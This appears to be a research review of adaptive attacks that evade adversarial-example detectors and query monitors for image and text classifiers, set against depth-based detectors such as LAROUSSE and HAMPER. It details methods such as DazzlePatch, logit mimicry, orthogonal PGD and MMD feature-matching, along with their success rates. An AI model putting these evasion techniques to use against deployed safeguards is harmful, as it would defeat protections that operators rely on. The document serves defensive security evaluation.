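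Decision-based attacks use only the final label. If the system has a detector, the attacker can count "accepted with the wrong label" as success and everything else as failure. The attacker can start from a clean image of another class and search along the line between it and the target image for the point where success turns into failure, then try new directions that bring this point closer to the target. The shape of the depth function affects the attack only through the detector's decisions.

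These attacks can need many queries. Decision-based attacks can take up to tens of thousands of very similar images, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026). The attack on k-winners-take-all used far more, with 20,000 altered images at each of 100 steps, or two million in total. Sending that many is feasible on the attacker's own computer but conspicuous on someone else's service.

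Newer attacks need fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, choose the first direction from the frequency patterns of the clean image, which takes no queries. They then reverse the direction of change for whole regions of pixels at a time and keep each reversal that brings the boundary closer. The direction can be partly wrong, since in experiments they cite, recovering the correct sign for the most important 20–30% of pixel gradients fooled classifiers more than 70% of the time. Blacklight, a monitor that looks for similar queries, detected none of their attacks.

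### How far query monitoring helps

Monitors can detect these searches by their regularities. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) presents a monitor called GWAD, which analyses the changes between successive queries instead of the images. Many attacks add a fresh random pattern to the same image each time. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random patterns are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so each change makes an angle of about 120 degrees with the one before. Ordinary users' queries don't show this regularity. GWAD detected more than 99% of attack queries, even when attackers varied the strength of the patterns.

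It did much worse against an attack that works differently. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) retested GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, three monitors whose inventors had reported that no attack succeeded. Against GWAD they used Square Attack, which changes square blocks of pixels and was not among the six attacks in GWAD's training data. For AdvQDet they designed DazzlePatch. DazzlePatch works on the centre of the image and surrounds it with the border of a different photograph in each query, so that the queries look unrelated. It restores the original border only at the end.

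| Monitor | Attack | Largest pixel change | Restarts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Square Attack | 0.01 | 0 | 63.8% |
| GWAD | Square Attack | 0.05 | 0 | 99.8% |
| QPA | Square Attack, many squares | 0.05 | 0 | 59.5% |
| QPA | Square Attack, many squares | 0.09 | 14 | 96.0% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 0 | 21.0% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.05 | 9 | 39.0% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 21 | 75.5% |
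| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 0.09 | 21 | 49.0% |

A restart simulates an attacker who waits until the monitor has cleared its memory and then begins again. DazzlePatch used at most 700 queries per run, so the most difficult images, which took 22 runs, needed up to 15,400 queries. AdvQDet still made attacks considerably harder, and cropping each image at random before checking it helped further. But Ali and colleagues found that AdvQDet confuses images that merely look alike. At the stricter of two similarity thresholds, it raised false alarms for 32% of signs with a speed limit of 30 and 73% of those with a limit of 80.

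Lee and colleagues try to reduce such false alarms with a second check, which looks for a pattern over time in the classifier's output probabilities. An attack leaves this pattern because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, while frames from a surveillance camera merely resemble one another. Their monitor detected up to 100% of attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%. It also withstood OARS, an adaptive attack that had defeated earlier monitors. However, DazzlePatch evaded AdvQDet, which had also withstood OARS.

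## Informed attackers against detectors that score internal features

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on a halfspace-mass depth detector, although a paper on another subject could contain one. The closest evidence comes from detectors that score the same feature vectors in other ways, for example by density or by nearest neighbours. Published attacks have defeated most of these, though researchers are less likely to publish attacks that fail.

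### How far the tests of depth detectors go

Colombo and colleagues say in an appendix that they focused on existing attacks. They suggest extending STAKEOUT with the method of Dynabench, which uses human feedback to attack a model. The people giving that feedback would be informed attackers if they could see which texts LAROUSSE rejects. The paper cites Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors and two other well-known studies of broken defences, so a standard for testing against informed attackers already existed.

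The abstract of Picot and colleagues' paper on HAMPER gives results only for supervised detection and reports no test against attackers who target the detector. The released code also suggests that the detector was not attacked. The user specifies a data set, an attack and a perturbation size, the adversarial images come from separate code, and none of the listed modules is for attacking the detector. The classifiers' weights are available, so other researchers could attack HAMPER without training new networks.

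### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They found that six did much worse than their inventors believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Against informed attackers, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Kernel density estimation is the one most like LAROUSSE. It takes an input's feature vector from the last hidden layer and measures how close it lies to those of training examples with the predicted label:

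KDE(x) = average over training examples s of exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²)

Here f gives the feature vector, and σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The detector rejects x if the density is too low. LAROUSSE uses the same layer, restriction to the predicted class and kind of threshold, but replaces density with depth.

On CIFAR-10, the density detector failed even without an adaptive attack. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than its clean original. Unsupervised depth detectors rely on a similar assumption, that attacks make features look less typical, and this result shows that the assumption can be wrong for a strong fixed attack. It can still hold for some networks, since later researchers found that a density detector caught many PGD attacks on the same data.

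On MNIST, the detector did catch attacks that weren't designed to evade it, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it in two phases. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then added a penalty for low density that fell to zero once the image had a higher density score than half of the training examples. The attack worked, but the average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice.

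The attack needed little knowledge of the detector's data. It used 100 random training examples in place of the whole set, and it worked just as well when the attacker had only a separate 5% of the data. An attacker could probably estimate a depth score from a small sample in the same way, because a depth score is also an average.

The other detectors in this table are neural networks trained on examples of attacks. The informed attacks succeeded against all four:

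| Detector | Data | Average change without detector | Average change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The network that examines inner layers resembles HAMPER, which also learns from attacked examples and can use several layers. The network caught 99% of simple fixed attacks. Against a stronger fixed attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of clean images. The informed attack needed changes 34% larger than before, but people still couldn't tell the altered images from the originals.

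Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and a separate detector together by treating "adversarial" as an extra class. They gave this class a logit that exceeds all the others exactly when the detector rejects the image. Any attack that can produce a chosen label can then also evade the detector.

This did not work at first against a detector that switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent handled the scale of the detector's score badly, and they defeated the detector by using a different loss function. Even a smoothed depth score could cause similar trouble, because a shift that affects the detector's decision may change the depth by only 0.01.

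### Copying the average logits of a class

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacked a detector that compares an image's logits with those of noisy copies. Its inventors had noticed that random noise tends to move an adversarial image's logits back towards the true class. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99% of fixed attacks and rejected only 1% of clean images.

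The inventors suggested that an informed attacker would look for changes that still work under noise. Hosseini and colleagues chose a different target. For each class, they calculated the average logits h of clean images and the average logits h′ of noisy copies. They then altered an image to reduce

0.25 × ‖z(x) − h‖ + 0.75 × ‖z(x + noise) − h′‖

where z gives the logits, and h and h′ belong to the wrong class that the attacker wants. They called this logit mimicry. They also trained a small neural network to detect attacks from the same logits. With changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, one noise level and a false positive rate of 5%, the two detectors caught the following shares of attacks:

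| Attack | Original test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.9% | 100% |
| Designed to work under noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

Under logit mimicry, both detectors rejected attacked images less often than clean ones. An evaluator who had stopped at the second attack would have thought the trained network was secure.

Logit mimicry should evade APPROVED, the depth detector that scores logits. If the logits of a class are roughly symmetric around their average, that average is near the deepest point, so an image whose logits come close to it would have a greater depth than most clean images. The attack uses only the classifier's gradient and never computes the detector's score, so the depth's lack of a gradient would not protect APPROVED. However, Hosseini and colleagues do not report how close the logits came to the average, and they attacked a convolutional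 network, whereas APPROVED was designed for vision transformers.

A new detector trained on mimicry attacks caught 62.7% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. When the attacker added this detector to the loss, it caught 1.7% of the resulting attacks. Another detector, repeatedly retrained against new attacks, caught only 2.9% of the final ones.

HAMPER's attack-aware variant is trained and tested on the same kind of attack, like the detector that caught 62.7%. It might fail in the same way once an attacker adapts to it.

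### Fooling the classifier and the detector in turn

An attack that adds a detector's score to its loss must weight that score. If the weight is too high, the image may pass the detector easily but keep its correct label, while if it is too low, the label changes but the detector catches the image. In both cases, the attack has used part of the permitted change to the image on a goal it had already reached.

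*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) describes a selective attack that pursues one goal at a time, so it needs no weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. The attack follows the classifier's gradient until the image has the chosen wrong label, then follows the detector's gradient. If the label changes back, it returns to the classifier's gradient.

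Changing the label and evading the detector can require conflicting moves, so that each step undoes the one before. The orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Suppose that in two dimensions, the best move for changing the label is (4, 1) and the best move for evading the detector is (−1, 0). Their sum, (3, 1), makes the image more suspicious to the detector. The orthogonal attack moves along (0, 1) instead, which still helps to change the label and barely changes the detector's score if the step is small.

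Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of images that received the wrong label the attacker chose and passed the detector, under the better of the two attacks they tried. The percentages in the last three column headings are the detector's false positive rates.

| Detector | What it examines | Best success in original tests | Changes up to 0.01, 5% | Changes up to 0.031, 5% | Changes up to 0.031, 50% |
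|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Similarity to planted weaknesses | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | Hidden activations | 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier | 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

A detector that rejects half of clean images would pass half of attacked images if it scored both kinds alike. In the last column, more than half of the attacked images passed each detector, so the detectors scored them as more ordinary than clean images.

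Dense layer analysis is the closest of the four to HAMPER. It trains a second network to tell clean and attacked images apart by their hidden activations. It was the hardest to evade with changes of up to 0.01. At that limit, the selective attack succeeded on 83% of images but the orthogonal attack on only 37%, so an evaluator who ran only the orthogonal attack would have greatly overestimated the defence.

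The steganalysis detector rounds the differences between neighboring pixels and counts how often one rounded value follows another. Rounding has no usable gradient, so Bryniarski and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the counts. They also replaced the detector's final stage, an ensemble that is hard to differentiate, with a small neural network. Their result is good evidence that attackers can manipulate the pixel statistics, but weaker evidence that they can evade the original detector.

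An evaluator could easily misuse the selective attack on a depth detector by following the gradient of the computed depth. That gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attack would stop altering the image as soon as its label changed. The image's features would then probably lie near the edge of the wrong class, where the depth is low and the detector works best. With a surrogate gradient, the attack would continue moving the features towards the centre of that class.

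### Matching clean images in every layer

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed the statistical indistinguishability attack for use against any detector that relies on statistical differences between attacked and clean features. The attack alters a batch of 250 images together, pushing each image toward a chosen wrong label and the features of the whole batch toward those of clean images with the same labels.

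It measures the resemblance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a similarity between two feature vectors that is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 with distance. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the clean set, plus the average within the attacked set, minus twice the average between the sets. For example, averages of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.0. If the attack mixes the two sets so thoroughly that all three averages are 0.6, the squared MMD is zero.

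MMD can also test a whole set of images for attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that such a test missed even fixed attacks, including one on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. But a later version, SAMMD, which compares feature vectors, detected three standard attacks every time with at most 50 attacked images. Fixed attacks are therefore much easier to detect from features than from pixels.

Kaya and colleagues first attacked one layer at a time in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. When they targeted the layer just before the logits, SAMMD applied to that layer flagged only 1% of sets of 100 attacked images, but detectors at most earlier layers still flagged between 80% and 100% of the sets. An attack on the fifth layer reduced detection there to 3% but left it at 100% in the fourteenth.

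LAROUSSE scores only the layer just before the logits, so an attacker would not have to match any other layer. Colombo and colleagues found that other layers also contain information useful for detection, and they suggest using it in future detectors. The results on single layers support this idea, but only against attackers who don't account for the extra layers.

When Kaya and colleagues added the MMD of every layer to the loss and changed each pixel by at most 0.03, the classifier gave 97% of the images the chosen label, and no layer's detector flagged more than 3% of the sets. Giving the MMD more weight made the images harder to detect, but the classifier mislabeled fewer of them. At the highest weight they tried, SAMMD flagged 0.3% of sets of 300 images, and only 58% of the images fooled the classifier.

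Copying the features of a single clean image in all layers did not work. Two images that are close in one layer can be far apart in another. For pairs of ships and horses, the rank correlation between distances was 0.77 for the second and fifth layers but only 0.16 for the second and fourteenth. The statistical attack lets an altered image resemble different clean images in different layers. In one example, the nearest clean images to an altered candle were an orange in the seventh layer, a lampshade in the twelfth and a bow tie in the seventeenth.

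The attack does not take much computing. On an ordinary graphics processor, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took ten minutes, or 0.6 seconds each.

### An attack that never uses the detector's score

Detectors that work on one image at a time are more practical than those that need a set of images. Kaya and colleagues tested four of these single-image detectors without adapting the attack to any of them. The table shows the percentage of clean images each detector rejected when set to catch 95% of attacks. Random guessing would reject 95% of clean images at that setting.

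| Detector | Score | PGD | Statistical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Kernel density before the logits | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | Probability under a model of each class, same layer | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | Response of the logits to noise | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | Nearest neighbours in every layer | 83% | 90% |

The density detector and I-Defender examine the same layer as LAROUSSE, and both became practically useless against informed attackers. JTLA is closer to HAMPER because it combines evidence from all layers, but its result is less informative. It did well against one fixed attack but was already poor against another, PGD, so its performance there had little room to fall.

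These results weaken the argument that a missing gradient protects a depth detector. The attack follows the gradient of the MMD through the classifier and never uses the detector's score. If attacked and clean features had the same distribution, any score calculated from them would also have the same distribution for both, and the detector's AUROC would be 50% whether or not the score had a gradient. With a finite number of images, the match is only approximate, and a depth score might pick up a difference that MMD misses. Another kind of detector, which trains a classifier to separate the two sets, did not find such a difference. It flagged at most 6% of sets of 300, compared with 7% for the MMD detectors.

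HAMPER may have an advantage over these detectors because its final classifier can use combinations of layers, while the attack matches each layer separately. Suppose clean images have either type A features in both of two layers or type B features in both, equally often. Attacked images that pair A with B, equally often in each order, would match the clean images perfectly in each layer, but a classifier using both layers could still detect all of them. An attacker who knew this could compare the layers jointly, but the search would be harder. No published experiment shows how much protection the combinations give.

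### When detection recovered

Detectors recovered somewhat when they had many attacked images to learn from. With 2,000 images from the statistical attack, half for tuning and half for testing, SAMMD flagged 78% of the attacked sets and 4% of the clean ones. The best single-layer detector flagged only 27% of the attacked sets. Against standard attacks, 50 images were enough for perfect detection.

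A defender could rarely use this result. SAMMD classifies a set of 1,000 images as a whole and assumes that they are either all attacked or all clean. That assumption fails when an attacker mixes a few altered images with ordinary ones. HAMPER classifies each image separately and could be trained on the statistical attack, but Hosseini and colleagues' experiments suggest that a new attack would soon undo the improvement.

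Limiting the attacker's access to the network made more difference. When Kaya and colleagues created the images on one ResNet-50 and sent them to another, the share classified with the attacker's chosen label fell from 97% to 46%. The detector in the best layer flagged 84% of sets of 100 images, compared with 3% when the attacker had access to the target network. An attacker without that access therefore has a harder task, although methods for making attacks transfer have improved.

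Adversarial training also helped. With changes of up to 0.03, only 42% of images received the chosen label on an adversarially trained network, and SAMMD flagged 37% of sets of 300, compared with 6% on the ordinary network. Allowing changes of up to 0.07 raised the attack's success to 82% and detection to 46%. According to McGill University, Picot's doctoral thesis includes both robust training and depth detectors, but its abstract presents them as separate methods. A depth detector on an adversarially trained network would be a natural combination to test.

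The same attack can make detectors miss out-of-distribution inputs. When set to catch 95% of house numbers from SVHN, the detector ReAct wrongly rejected 19% of CIFAR-10 images. After the house numbers were changed by at most 0.01, catching 95% of them meant rejecting 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, which is no better than guessing. No comparable test has been run on TRUSTED and other depth detectors for unfamiliar text, and an attacker can't make equally small changes to words.

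### Attacks since 2023

More recent attacks use simple models of clean features to similar effect. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) describes an attack on medical image classifiers that models the features of clean images as a mixture of Gaussians and moves the features of attacked images towards them. On photographs of the inside of the eye, a mixture of 64 Gaussians worked slightly better than smaller ones, because too few Gaussians describe the features only roughly. With changes limited to 1/256 per pixel, the attack clearly outperformed four other informed attacks, especially against detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance and on LID.

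All five attacks weakened the detectors. Two of them copied the features of a clean image, chosen either at random or because it was already close. An attacker could use any of these methods against a depth detector, since the mixture and the copied features both provide a smooth target, which the depth does not.

Some defences still use an extra class for suspicious inputs, one of the approaches in Carlini and Wagner's study. In *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, Jatho (2026) examined how existing attacks fail against classifiers with a "none of the above" class and adapted the attacks to address those failures. Using the adapted attacks, Jatho showed that such a class is not a sufficient defence by itself. Testing only with the unadapted attacks would have made the defence look stronger than it is.

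A new detector may be insecure even if its paper reports an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, all from papers that had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have been enough to break them all. Kaya and colleagues defeated five detectors, three of which had passed their inventors' adaptive tests. A convincing test of a depth detector would therefore have to include a surrogate gradient and a direct attack on the features, and probably an attack designed for that particular detector.

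### The limit set by classification

Tramèr's theorem gives a more general reason for doubt. It shows that a detector that withstands changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. The theorem uses only the detector's decisions and the labels of accepted inputs, so it applies equally to detectors with and without gradients.

Its weakness is that the resulting classifier takes too long to run. For CIFAR-10 images and an ε of 8/255, the classifier would have to search changes of up to 4/255 in each of the image's 3,072 pixel values. Each pixel value has nine possible settings, so the classifier would have to search about 10²⁹³¹ images.

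For text, the search can be much smaller. The argument also works if one measures a change by the number of replaced words, provided that every permitted replacement can be reversed. Suppose that LAROUSSE withstood all replacements of up to four words in a 100-word text, with 50 permitted substitutes for each word. This would imply a classifier that withstands all replacements of up to two words. To classify a text, it would have to search about 12.4 million variants, which is slow but possible on current hardware.
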